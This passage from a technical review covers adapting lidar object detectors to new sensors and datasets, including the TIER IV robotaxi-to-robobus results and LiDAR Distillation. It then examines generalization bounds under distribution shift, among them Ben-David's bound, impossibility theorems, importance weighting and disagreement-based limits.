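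The detector trained on robotaxi data scored 53.1 on the robobus, compared with 62.0 for one trained on robobus data. The table shows how the classes contributed and what further training achieved, also using scores from the robobus.

| Training | mAP | Car | Truck | Bus | Bicycle | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi data only | 53.1 | 72.0 | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.9 | 65.0 |
| Robotaxi, then 10% of robobus data | 61.8 | 73.7 | 46.7 | 70.9 | 53.2 | 64.5 |
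| Robotaxi, then all robobus data | 64.6 | 74.6 | 45.9 | 82.1 | 55.8 | 64.6 |
| Both together | 64.5 | 75.0 | 45.5 | 86.6 | 51.2 | 63.9 |
| Both, then robobus data for selected layers | 65.6 | 75.5 | 46.4 | 89.5 | 54.0 | 62.6 |
| Robotaxi, then pseudo-labelled robobus data | 52.0 | 72.0 | 46.1 | 40.5 | 42.6 | 58.6 |

Most of the drop is in a single class, buses, though Tanaka and colleagues attribute it to the sensors. The robotaxi detector scored 50 points lower on buses than the detector trained on both datasets, 3 points lower on cars and less than 1 point lower on trucks, and it scored slightly higher on pedestrians. Without buses, the robotaxi detector averages 57.2 and the detector trained on both datasets averages 58.9.

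The robotaxi detector scored only 49.7 on buses even on its own rig. Adding the robobus data to its training raised that score to 66.4. Since the rig's lidars had not changed, the robobus recordings probably contain more buses, or more varied ones. Part of the 8.9-point drop therefore probably comes from different training examples rather than from the lidars. A test with both rigs on the same drives, or with equal numbers of buses in both training sets, would separate the causes.

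Training on both datasets raised mAP by 4.7 points on the robotaxi and 2.5 on the robobus, although the study's text attributes the larger gain to the robobus. Most of the robotaxi's gain came from better detection of buses, and detection of cars did not improve. The combined set has more frames than either dataset alone, so the study does not show whether adding frames from a second rig helps more than adding the same number from the first.

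Tanaka and colleagues then continued training on one rig at a time, changing different parts of the network. CenterPoint has an encoder that converts points into features, a backbone and a neck that process these features across the scene, and a head that produces the boxes. Changing only the backbone and neck worked best, scoring 64.7 on the robotaxi and 65.6 on the robobus. Changing the whole network scored 64.1 and 65.1, and changing only the head scored slightly lower on both than no further training.

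Training only the head failed, which is consistent with the idea that a new rig affects how the network encodes the scene more than how it predicts objects. But training only the backbone and neck beats training the whole network by only about half a point, and those two parts hold 95 per cent of the parameters, so the method barely restricts the training. As further evidence, the appendix reports that the weights of the robotaxi and robobus networks differ most, in relative terms, in the neck. Two networks trained separately on the same data can also end up with different weights, so the comparison would need that difference as a baseline.

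### A few labels, or none

Labelling 10 per cent of the robobus data raised mAP from 53.1 to 61.8, closing nearly the whole gap to the detector trained on robobus data alone. Labelling 20 per cent raised it to 62.9, and 50 per cent to 63.4. A small share of local data helped much less in the move from Boston to Singapore, where 5 per cent hardly improved the planned paths.

Bus detection still depended on the amount of data more than the average shows. The bus score rose from 36.4 to 70.9 with the first tenth of the data, then to 74.4, 78.0 and 82.1 as the share grew, while the scores for cars and pedestrians moved by about a point. A developer who stopped at 10 per cent because mAP had levelled off would leave the bus score 16 points below the one from joint training.

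The cost also depends on how the developer picks the tenth. Neighbouring frames of a drive are nearly alike, so a tenth of the frames spread over every drive contains most of the scenes, while a tenth taken from a few drives would contain far fewer places and situations.

Tanaka and colleagues also tried training without robobus labels. They used a larger and slower detector, with a much finer grid, to produce pseudo-labels (predictions that serve as labels in training). Further training on these pseudo-labels lowered mAP from 53.1 to 52.0, or to 52.3 when they updated only the backbone and neck. Scores for buses and trucks rose a little, but the pedestrian score fell by more than 6 points. If the larger detector misses a pedestrian, training teaches the smaller one to treat that pedestrian as background. In *LiDAR Distillation*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2022) saw a similar loss with ST3D,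 a self-training method, when only the number of beams had changed.

### Why more datasets can make a detector worse

Tanaka and colleagues argue that joint training can lower accuracy, citing results from *MDT3D* in which detectors trained on several datasets scored well below detectors trained on the test dataset. The comparison doesn't support their argument, because Soum-Fontez and colleagues trained each multi-dataset detector on three datasets and tested it on a fourth that it had never seen. The low scores therefore mainly reflect the lack of training data from the test dataset.

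A fairer comparison is with a detector trained on one other dataset. The table gives mAP for CenterPoint. All versions trained on the same total number of scans, about a million.

| Tested on | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the best single other dataset | Trained on the three others |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 47.4 | 43.0 (ONCE) | 41.8 |
| ONCE | 60.2 | 28.8 (Waymo) | 38.2 |
| nuScenes | 18.4 | 7.2 (Waymo) | 11.0 |
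| Waymo | 40.2 | 13.0 (ONCE) | 6.4 |

The mixture helped on ONCE and nuScenes, made little difference on KITTI and halved the score on Waymo. Detectors trained only on KITTI or nuScenes scored 3.0 and 0.9 on Waymo, so replacing two thirds of the ONCE scans with KITTI and nuScenes scans probably diluted the useful examples. The mixture is a reasonable choice when a developer doesn't know beforehand which single dataset would transfer best, as is usually the case.

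*Uni3D* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence that merging datasets can do harm, as it tested on datasets that were part of the training data. Voxel-RCNN, a lidar detector, had an AP of 75.1 for vehicles on Waymo when trained on Waymo alone, but 66.7 when nuScenes was added. Its AP for cars on nuScenes also fell, from 39.1 when trained on nuScenes alone to 31.7 when trained on both.

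Zhang and colleagues name two groups of causes. The point clouds differ in range, density and object sizes. The datasets also follow different labelling rules, for example for trucks, and a single network has to satisfy all of these rules at the same time.

Much of the lost performance could be recovered. Neural networks commonly rescale the features in each layer to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the network uses one mean and variance for both datasets, neither set of features is properly centred. Computing them separately for each dataset, and measuring heights from the ground, brought Voxel-RCNN's score back to 75.2 on Waymo and raised it to 40.8 on nuScenes. The software must then be told which lidar each scan comes from, and a new lidar needs its own statistics.

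The TIER IV datasets lack most of these conflicts because one company recorded them in one region and labelled them by one set of rules. This is the most likely reason that simply combining them worked. Other datasets can also help when labels from the new lidar are scarce, provided the training method handles the differences. Trained on only 5 per cent of the nuScenes frames, Voxel-RCNN scored 16.2 for cars. Adding KITTI with the *Uni3D* method raised this to 34.4.

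### Removing beams and inventing them

If the new lidar has fewer beams than the old one, a developer can delete beams from the old recordings and train on the result. The labels remain valid because deleting beams doesn't change the cars' positions. *LiDAR Distillation* was an influential early version of this idea.

Wei and colleagues first group the points of each scan by vertical angle to find out which beam each belongs to. They then work out how many beams to keep. For a source with vertical field of view Vs and a target with B beams across Vt, the equivalent number is

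B′ = (Vs / Vt) × B

The 32 beams of nuScenes cover 40 degrees vertically and Waymo's cover 20, so a Waymo scan has to be thinned to 16 beams, not 32, to match the nuScenes spacing. Each nuScenes beam also holds about half as many points as a Waymo beam, so every second point has to be removed from each remaining beam.

Training only on thinned scans discards the detail in the full scans. Wei and colleagues use two copies of the detector, a teacher trained on the full scans and a student that starts with the teacher's weights and trains on the thinned ones. The student learns from the labels, and its training also penalises differences between its internal features and the teacher's around likely objects. If the target lidar has far fewer beams, they halve the number of beams in steps, using the student from each step as the teacher for the next.

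PointPillars was trained on full KITTI scans and tested on thinned ones to isolate the effect of the beams. The scores are 3D AP for cars of moderate difficulty at an IoU of 0.7.

| Test scans | Trained on 64 beams | With *LiDAR Distillation* |
|---|---|---|
| 32 beams | 65.9 | 70.2 |
| 32 beams, half the points in each | 57.8 | 67.0 |
| 16 beams | 47.5 | 59.9 |
| 16 beams, half the points in each | 38.8 | 55.2 |

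A detector trained from scratch on 32-beam scans scored 67.0, only about a point more than the one trained on 64-beam scans. At 32 beams, most of the method's gain came from the teacher. Wei and colleagues report that matching the density matters more when the difference in beam count is larger.

In a real transfer from Waymo to nuScenes, the method raised 3D AP for the detector PV-RCNN from 21.5 to 25.6. Correcting for car size raised it only to 22.3, so the lidar mattered more than the cars for this pair of largely American datasets. Zhang and colleagues reached 41.1 by training PV-RCNN on nuScenes itself, which suggests that the method closed only about a fifth of the gap, though their set-up differs somewhat. Wei and colleagues therefore go too far when they call point density the key factor.

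Specialising a detector for one lidar can also make it less accurate on another. With another detector, SECOND-IoU, AP on nuScenes rose from 17.2 to 22.9 while AP on Waymo fell from 54.0 to 40.0. A company with both lidars in its fleet would need a separate model for each.

Later researchers have tried to prepare detectors for sparse lidars in general. *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D* (Eskandar, 2024) found that altering the training scans lets detectors generalise to low-resolution sensors. *Improving Generalization Ability for 3D Object Detection by Learning Sparsity-invariant Features* (2025) subsamples the beams of a single source dataset for the same purpose.

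The alternative is to add the missing beams to the sparse scans. Wei and colleagues tried this on 32-beam KITTI scans. Interpolating between the beams lowered AP from 65.9 on the untouched scans to 54.6, and a network trained to fill the gaps lowered it to 62.6.

Removing beams leaves only points that a lidar measured, whereas adding beams requires guessing what lies between them. At 50 m, the gap between beams 1.33 degrees apart is 1.16 m, enough to hide most of a child. If one beam hits the roof of a car at 50 m and the next passes over it and hits a wall at 70 m, interpolation puts a point in empty air at 60 m and blurs the car's outline. The vehicle also has to compute the added points for every scan, whereas removing beams is done once, before training. *Sensor Domain Adaptation for 3D Object Detection via LiDAR Super-Resolution* (Goo, Zeng and Boehm, 2026) still takes this approach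 for low-cost sensors, so the results from 2022 may not settle the question.

Thinning old scans doesn't show what a lidar in a new position would record, because those scans contain no points on surfaces visible only from the new position. It also can't turn old 32-beam recordings into training data for a 64-beam lidar. A developer who upgrades could thin the new lidar's scans on the vehicle until they resemble the old ones, but that would discard the detail the new lidar was bought for.

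## The classical bound on error in a new domain

Researchers needed labelled data from the target to measure the drops in the experiments above. A developer planning a move would prefer a limit on the error before paying for those labels. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves the best-known limit of this kind. The limit is the sum of the model's error in the source, a measure of how much the inputs differ between source and target, and a term called λ that depends on the correct labels in the target.

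### The terms of the bound

The bound covers models that answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image patch contains a pedestrian. It doesn't apply directly to box positions or AP. For every model h in a class H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(D_S, D_T) + λ

- H is the set of all models that training could produce, for instance one network with every possible setting of its weights.
- D_S and D_T are the distributions of inputs, p(x), in the source and the target.
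- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target inputs on which h gives the wrong answer.
- d(D_S, D_T) is the HΔH-divergence, which compares how models in H behave on the two sets of inputs.
- λ is the lowest combined error, ε_S + ε_T, that any single model in H could reach.

The divergence considers every pair of models h′ and h″ in H and how often the two disagree in each domain:

d(D_S, D_T) = 2 × max | P_S(h′ ≠ h″) − P_T(h′ ≠ h″) |

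The divergence ranges from 0 to 2. If two pedestrian models disagree on 1 per cent of summer patches and 31 per cent of winter patches, the divergence is at least 0.6 and adds at least 30 percentage points to the bound. Checking whether two models disagree requires no labels, so unlabelled recordings are enough to estimate this term.

λ is zero if the same rule gives the right answer in both domains and belongs to H, as *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes. A richer class can lower λ because it contains more candidates, but it can raise the divergence for the same reason.

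### How the proof works

Let h* be the model with the lowest combined error. The proof uses the triangle inequality, which here means that if two models disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong.

1. If h is wrong on a target input, then either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus the share of target inputs on which h and h* disagree.
2. By the definition of the divergence, that share exceeds the corresponding share in the source by at most ½ d.
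3. Where h and h* disagree on a source input, at least one is wrong. The share in the source is therefore at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Adding these up gives ε_S(h) + ½ d + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two terms sum to λ. Suppose h is wrong on 4 per cent of summer patches, h* is wrong on 2 per cent in summer and 5 per cent in winter, and no pair's rate of disagreement changes by more than 10 points between the seasons. The winter error of h is then at most 4 + 10 + 7 = 21 per cent.

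In practice, the developer has only a sample of m′ unlabelled inputs from each domain. The full theorem therefore adds a term for sampling error, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

4 × √( (2v × ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′ )

Here v is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how many different labellings its models can produce. For a linear classifier with 1,600 features, v is 1,601. With 100,000 images from each domain and δ = 0.05, this term alone is 250 per cent. Reducing it to 10 per cent would take about 98 million images from each domain. Neural networks usually have a far larger VC dimension.

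### Training a classifier to tell the domains apart

Nobody can check every pair of models in a large class, so researchers use a substitute from an earlier paper, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. They label every source input 0 and every target input 1, then train a classifier to tell them apart. With equal numbers of both and an error rate of e, the proxy distance is

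proxy distance = 2 × (1 − 2e)

A classifier that can only guess has an error of 50 per cent and gives a distance of 0. A perfect one gives 2.

Summer and winter images are easy to tell apart by snow and bare trees. If a classifier does so with 1 per cent error, the proxy distance is 2 × (1 − 0.02) = 1.96, and half of it adds 98 points to the bound. With a source error of 3 per cent, the limit on the winter error is at least 101 per cent, even if λ is zero. Every model satisfies such a limit, so it gives the developer no information. (The earlier paper adds the whole distance, which makes the limit 199 per cent.)

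Even if the source error and λ were both zero, the bound would fall below 50 per cent, the error of a coin toss, only if the season classifier were wrong on more than a quarter of the images. For the bound to be 10 per cent or lower, the classifier would have to be wrong on at least 45 per cent of them.

The proxy differs from the theorem's divergence in two ways. The divergence is defined on the regions where two models in H disagree, while the proxy uses a single model from H to separate the domains. Training also may not find the model that separates them best, since that search is intractable even for linear classifiers. Ben-David and colleagues point out that both differences make the proxy a lower bound on the divergence measured on the sample, whereas the theorem needs an upper bound. A proxy of 1.96 is therefore enough to show that the bound is useless, but at 0.1 the divergence could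 still be large, because a better classifier might separate the domains or two models in H might disagree much more often in winter.

### Why λ needs target labels

Suppose a model must decide whether traffic beyond a broken white line on the left moves in the same direction as the vehicle. In the American training data, the answer is always yes. The developer then receives unlabelled images of empty roads from a new country, where the markings look the same. Assume that the models in H take only the markings as input.

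The images fit two possible situations. In the first, the new country follows the American rule, so a model that always answers yes is right in both countries and λ is 0. In the second, the line separates opposing traffic, as it can in Germany. Any model in H answers yes on the same share r of the images in both countries, so it is wrong on 1 − r of the American images and r of the foreign ones. These errors add up to 1, so λ is 1. The model trained in the United States has an error of 0 per cent in the first situation and 100 per cent in the second, although the unlabelled images, the source error and the divergence are the same in both. A developer who watched the recordings might work out the rule from oncoming cars, but that would be a way of labelling the images.

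Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Estimating λ requires the target error of h*, and a developer with enough labelled target data to measure that error accurately would not need to adapt a source model. In their experiments on product reviews, they treat λ as negligible.

Most later bounds keep a term of this kind. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, list 25 bounds, 22 of which contain a term that can't be estimated without target labels. They also tested a few bounds numerically on neural networks. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) still describes evaluating λ as generally impractical.

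### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no training method can guarantee success unless both λ and the divergence are small. This holds for any number of labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. A small λ and a small divergence are together enough for learning, but covariate shift cannot replace either of them.

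- With covariate shift and a small λ but no limit on the divergence, there are source and target inputs for which every method can fail. However many samples it uses, some assignment of right answers satisfies both assumptions, yet with probability of at least one half the trained model has a target error of at least 50 per cent. The theorem assumes that, on some part of the inputs, H contains models whose "yes" regions lie one inside the other, as they do for models that apply a threshold to a number.
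- With covariate shift and a small divergence but no limit on λ, the conclusion is the same. The theorem assumes that the VC dimension of H is much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

Each proof constructs two worlds that the learner cannot tell apart. To see why the divergence matters, suppose the summer images show no snow and every winter image shows a white strip beside the lane. The strip is a paved shoulder in one world and a ditch in the other. If H contains two models that are both right in summer, one answering "shoulder" in snow and the other "ditch", then λ is zero in both worlds. Any method receives the same data in both worlds and so produces the same model. That model's winter error rates in the two worlds add up to 100 per cent, so its error is at least 50 per cent in one of them.

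The white lines illustrate why λ matters. Suppose the images from the two countries differ in some detail that no model in H uses, such as the shape of the number plates on parked cars. No image then occurs in both countries, and a rule that uses the plates can be right in both. Covariate shift therefore holds, but this does not reduce the error of any model in H. Ben-David and colleagues add that when the number of possible inputs is far larger than the number of samples, the samples from the two domains are unlikely to share an input. Any labels are then consistent with covariate shift, so the data cannot refute the assumption.

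Unlabelled target data can be useful despite these theorems. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, describe settings in which such data provably reduce the number of labelled source examples a learner needs. The settings require strong assumptions about how the domains relate, and the learner still needs many samples in total.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, propose a bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the right answers in the two domains. This difference is zero under covariate shift, which seems to contradict the second impossibility theorem. In the number plates example, the source error, the divergence and the difference are all zero, yet the target error is 100 per cent. Zhao and colleagues state their bound for any class of models, but the lemma behind it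 applies only to functions within the class. The bound therefore requires the rule for the right answers to belong to H, and a developer cannot check this without target labels either.

### When aligning features raises the error

Many adaptation methods are designed to shrink the divergence term in the bound. They train a network until its internal features have nearly the same distribution in the source and the target, often by adversarial feature alignment. But the original bound holds for fixed features, as *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out. Changing the features also changes λ, because λ is then defined over models that use the new features.

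Zhao and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the right answer is yes above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the right answer is yes below 1.5. A model that outputs yes only between −0.5 and 1.5 is right in both domains, so λ is 0. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, but the right answers are then opposite at every point. λ is then 1, and a model with no source error is wrong on every target input.

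The frequency of yes is one half in both domains here. If the frequencies differ, as under label shift, alignment causes errors for another reason. Zhao and colleagues prove that

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ × ( J(Y_S, Y_T) − J(Z_S, Z_T) )²

J is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. Y_S and Y_T are the true class frequencies, and Z_S and Z_T are the feature distributions. The inequality holds when the class frequencies differ at least as much as the feature distributions. Perfectly aligning the features makes the distance between Z_S and Z_T zero, so the combined error cannot be zero if the class frequencies differ.

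Suppose that 50 per cent of city images and 10 per cent of suburban images contain a cyclist. J(Y_S, Y_T) is then 0.38, and with perfect alignment the combined error is at least 7 per cent. Counting gives a stronger result. Perfect alignment makes the feature distributions identical, so the model predicts a cyclist equally often in both places. If it makes no errors in the city, it predicts a cyclist in 50 of every 100 suburban images. Only 10 of every 100 contain one, so at least 40 of those predictions are false alarms. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not necessarily the tightest.

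They also aligned features between three collections of handwritten and street-number digits with different class frequencies. In all four transfers, accuracy on the target rose in fewer than 10 iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't show that the different class frequencies caused the fall. Kirchmeyer, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2021) say in *Mapping Conditional Distributions for Domain Adaptation Under Generalized Target Shift* that adversarial alignment is also prone to instability.

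One response is to estimate the target's class frequencies and reweight the source data before aligning. Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues, in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, assume that objects of the same class have the same features in both domains, even if class frequencies differ. Kirchmeyer and colleagues relax this assumption and prove that their method recovers the target frequencies without target labels. Their proof still requires, among other conditions, that matching each source class to the same class in the target takes no more total change in the features than any other matching. If cyclists in winter clothing looked more like summer pedestrians than summer cyclists, and pedestrians in winter clothing looked more like summer cyclists than summer pedestrians, the method could swap the two classes.

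### A useless bound and a working model

The bound allows for the worst pair of models in H, and the trained model may behave like neither. If two networks in H agree on every summer image and disagree on every snowy one, the divergence is large, even if snow does not affect the trained pedestrian detector.

The impossibility paper illustrates the gap with an example in which each image is described by its brightness, from 0 to 1, and H contains models that answer yes below some threshold and no above it. Summer images are spread evenly over the range. The right answer in summer is yes below 0.85, no from 0.85 to 0.95, and yes above that. The best summer model sets its threshold at 0.85 and is wrong on 5 per cent of summer images. All winter images are brighter than 0.95.

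| Right answer in winter | Source error | Half the divergence | λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 5% | 95% | 10% | 110% | 100% |
| Always no | 5% | 95% | 5% | 105% | 0% |

The bound is almost the same for a model that is always wrong and one that is never wrong. A common correction, retraining with more weight on summer images that resemble winter ones, reverses the outcome. The retrained model outputs yes for bright images, so its error falls to 0 per cent in the upper row and rises to 100 per cent in the lower one.

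Real data also show that a model can be useful despite a large proxy distance. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and colleagues trained a program on financial news to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, then tested it on biomedical abstracts. They compared three ways of turning text into features.

| Features | Proxy distance | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| Original words and contexts | 1.80 | 25.3% |
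| Random combinations | 0.22 | 56.1% |
| Features chosen to correspond in both domains | 0.21 | 21.6% |

With the original features, the distance was near its maximum, but the program still labelled about three quarters of the words correctly. The random combinations had a distance of 0.22 but more than twice the error, because they had lost much of the information needed for the task. A developer who compared features by proxy distance alone would rank the random combinations above the original features.

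The comparison is more useful when the features stay the same. In experiments on product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues found that source domains with a larger proxy distance led to higher target errors, even where the distance was too large for the bound to be meaningful. A developer could therefore use the proxy to choose between existing datasets, provided λ is small for all of them.

*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* suggests that a large λ is unrealistic when the class of models is rich enough. This may not hold for road data, because datasets can have conflicting labelling rules, as Argoverse and nuScenes do for some pickups. If such pickups looked identical in both datasets and made up 5 per cent of the vehicle images in each, every model would mislabel them in one dataset or the other, and λ would be at least 5 per cent. A richer class would help only if its models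 could tell from an image which dataset it came from. Developers can find such conflicts before labelling any target images by comparing the labelling instructions.

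## Bounds that give a number, and what assurance can do with them

The classical bound is usually too loose to be useful, and it contains λ, which a developer can't estimate without target labels. Other methods avoid λ by making a stronger assumption about how the source and target are related. They produce usable numbers, but any safety argument based on them depends on whether the assumption is true.

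### Reweighting the source errors

Importance weighting calculates the target error from labelled source data. It assumes that the shift is a covariate shift and that every input in the target can also occur in the source. If err(x) is the model's error on input x, then

ε_T = Σ p_T(x) × err(x) = Σ p_S(x) × w(x) × err(x), where w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

The weight w(x) is how many times as common an input x is in the target as in the source. Suppose snow appears in 1 per cent of source frames but 20 per cent of frames in operation.

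| Condition | Share of source | Share of operation | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 80% | 0.81 | 2% |
| Snow | 1% | 20% | 20 | 15% |

The average error is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 15 = 2.13 per cent in the source and 0.80 × 2 + 0.20 × 15 = 4.6 per cent in operation. The average rises because difficult frames are more common in operation, even though the model's error on each kind of frame is unchanged.

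Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. A common rule divides the number of frames by the average squared weight, which is 4.65 here, so 10,000 source frames give about as much information as 2,150 equally weighted ones. The rule does not account for errors being concentrated in the snow. Only about 100 of the 10,000 frames show snow, and the model fails on about 15 of them. Each of those errors adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, so if chance produced five fewer, the estimate would fall from 4.6 to 3.6 per cent. The standard error is 0.78 points, about what 720 labelled frames recorded in operation would give.

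If the source contains no snow, the weight would be 0.20 divided by zero, which is undefined. The clear frames contribute 1.6 points to the error in operation, and the snowy frames could add between 0 and 20 points. The developer therefore knows only that the error is between 1.6 and 21.6 per cent.

The calculation also treats all snow as alike. If the source frames show a dusting in Karlsruhe and the vehicle will drive through deep drifts in Ithaca, the 15 per cent error may not apply. A developer can instead estimate a weight for each source image by training a classifier to tell source from target. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both, a source image that it scores as 95 per cent likely to come from the target gets a weight of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. But if the two domains are easy to tell apart, as summer and winter are, almost every source image gets a weight near zero and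 the estimate depends on a few unusual frames.

### Bounds calculated for neural networks

Breitholtz and Johansson tested whether four approaches, including importance weighting, could give a guaranteed bound for a neural network. Two of the bounds came from earlier papers. They adapted the other two themselves, one using importance weights and the other using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of inputs.

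All four use PAC-Bayes analysis, which bounds the average error of networks drawn at random from a distribution over network weights. The developer fixes one distribution, the prior, without using the data that will go into the bound. Training then produces another, the posterior. The limit rises with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. With the free parameter in the importance-weighted bound set to one half,

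target error ≤ 2 × weighted source error + 2 × w_max × (KL + ln(1/δ)) / m

where w_max is the largest weight, m is the number of labelled source frames used for the bound, and 1 − δ is the confidence. The next table applies this to the snow example with 10,000 frames and 95 per cent confidence.

| Largest weight | Weighted source error | KL divergence | Limit on target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 2.13% | 100 | 6.3% |
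| 20 | 4.6% | 0 | 10.4% |
| 20 | 4.6% | 100 | 50.4% |
| 20 | 4.6% | 1,000 | 410% |

The largest weight multiplies the KL term, so a shift can make the bound useless for a network that has moved moderately far from its prior, even if the bound would be useful without the shift.

Breitholtz and Johansson used two image tasks. The first was sorting handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9, with plain and coloured backgrounds mixed in different proportions in the source and the target. The second was classifying chest X-rays by whether they showed any finding. The largest weight was about 11 in both tasks. All four bounds were above 100 per cent when the prior used no training data.

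Breitholtz and Johansson then trained each network briefly on part of the source data and centred the prior on the result. They continued training on all the source data and calculated the bounds on the part not used for the prior. This brought some of the limits below 50 per cent. The lowest came from one of the published bounds, which has a term that requires target labels, and they supplied those labels for the comparison. The importance-weighted bound gave a limit almost as low without target labels.

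This success occurs because, early in training, the posterior has hardly moved from the prior, so the KL divergence is close to zero. The bound then amounts to a weighted test on source images that the prior had not used.

The tasks were also favourable by design. Breitholtz and Johansson built the source and target by mixing datasets, so they knew the weights exactly and the source covered the target. For the X-rays, they put 20 per cent of one hospital dataset into the source and used the rest as the target. This gave the source about 22,400 labelled images of the target kind, enough for a developer to test the model on directly. Breitholtz and Johansson warn that even a small error in estimated weights could change the bound considerably.

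### Certificates for every nearby distribution

A developer who doesn't know the target distribution can instead ask for the worst error over all distributions within a certain distance of the source. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, measure this with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common:

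H² = 1 − Σ √(p_S × p_T)

The sum covers every combination of input and right answer. For a model with source error ε and a chosen radius ρ, their theorem simplifies to

worst error ≤ ε + 2ρ(1 − ρ²) × √(2 − ρ²) × √(ε(1 − ε)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2ε)

The calculation needs only the model's errors on labelled source data, so it works for a network of any size or design. Weber and colleagues report the first useful certificates of this kind for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They also derive a version that accounts for the limited number of source samples.

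In the snow example, the two distributions are 0.256 apart if they differ only in the share of snow. For a source error of 2.13 per cent, the certificate at that radius is 23.8 per cent, while the actual error in operation is 4.6 per cent. The certificate is higher because it also covers a target in which exactly the frames the model gets wrong become more common.

A certificate of 4.6 per cent requires a radius of 0.05. If snow is the only difference, this radius allows its share to rise only from 1 to 2.9 per cent.

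The developer has to justify the radius, because the theorem does not supply it. Weather records can show how often it snows, but not how the images differ within each kind of weather. Unlabelled recordings can only show that a radius is too small. For example, if a classifier tells summer from winter images with 1 per cent error, the Hellinger distance between the two is at least 0.89, and the certificate for the model above exceeds 99 per cent.

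The distance compares the correct labels as well as the images, so the certificate also covers conditional shift if the radius is large enough. But if white lines mean the opposite in the new country, the distance is 1 even when the images look identical.

### Limits from a model that disagrees

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for a plausible alternative set of answers under which the model would do badly in the target. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. Neither requires target labels. The limit, with confidence 1 − δ, is

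ε_T ≤ source error + (disagreement in target − disagreement in source) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) × ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_S × n_T) )

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target samples. Suppose the model is wrong on 2 per cent of summer images, and the critic disagrees with it on 3 per cent of summer images and 15 per cent of winter ones. With 10,000 samples from each season and 99 per cent confidence, the last term is 3.4 points. The limit on the winter error is then 2 + 12 + 3.4 = 17.4 per cent.

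Unlike the classical divergence, this method considers only the model the developer wants to use. In exchange, it assumes that, from source to target, the model's disagreement with the right answers rises no more than its disagreement with the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. The case for it is therefore empirical. They point to earlier experiments in which simple rules, applied to the features a network had learned, stayed accurate under large shifts.

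The white lines show how the assumption can fail. If the network's features for a broken white line are the same in both countries, no critic can match the model's outputs in one country and differ from them in the other. If a model made no errors on 10,000 American images, the limit on its error rate abroad, calculated from 10,000 foreign images, would be 3.4 per cent, even if it was wrong on every foreign image.

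Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image classification benchmarks, including satellite and medical images but no road scenes. The table shows how often the true error stayed within the limit and how far, on average, the limit was from the true error. The critic used either all of the network's features or only its logits, the raw scores for each class. ATC is an earlier method that estimates the error from the model's confidence.

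| Method | Within limit, ordinary training | Average distance (points) | Within limit, aligned features | Average distance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on all features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
| Critic on logits | 98.9% | 15.0 | 75.0% | 9.4 |
| ATC estimate | 30.0% | 6.7 | 18.3% | 8.4 |

The version of the bound that always held overstated the error by 28 points on average for ordinary models. Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) gave estimates closer to the true error, but it underestimated the error in 70 per cent of cases, so it is unsuitable as an upper limit.

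Adversarial feature alignment made the logit version of the bound fail in a quarter of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this, because the critic must distinguish source data from target data to disagree with the model only on the target, and aligned features make that difficult. A developer who aligns the features can therefore lower the bound without lowering the error.

Training the critic is also difficult. Counting disagreements gives the training algorithm no gradient, so researchers replace the count with a smooth loss. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loss used by Rosenfeld and Garg can miss the strongest critic when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data. A weaker critic lowers the limit, which may then be false. The loss proposed in the paper found the larger discrepancy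 in almost 80 per cent of 130 combinations of model and shift.

Marchant and colleagues also found that, with either loss, the true error exceeded the limit more often than δ allows when δ was small. Rosenfeld and Garg had not found this, but they excluded models with aligned features from that count. The difference matters because a safety argument would normally need a small δ.

### Disagreement without a shift

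*Bound to Disagree* also uses disagreement on unlabelled data, but it does not bound the error under a shift. In this work, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) compare a large network with a simpler surrogate whose error they can bound:

error of network ≤ error of surrogate + limit on their disagreement

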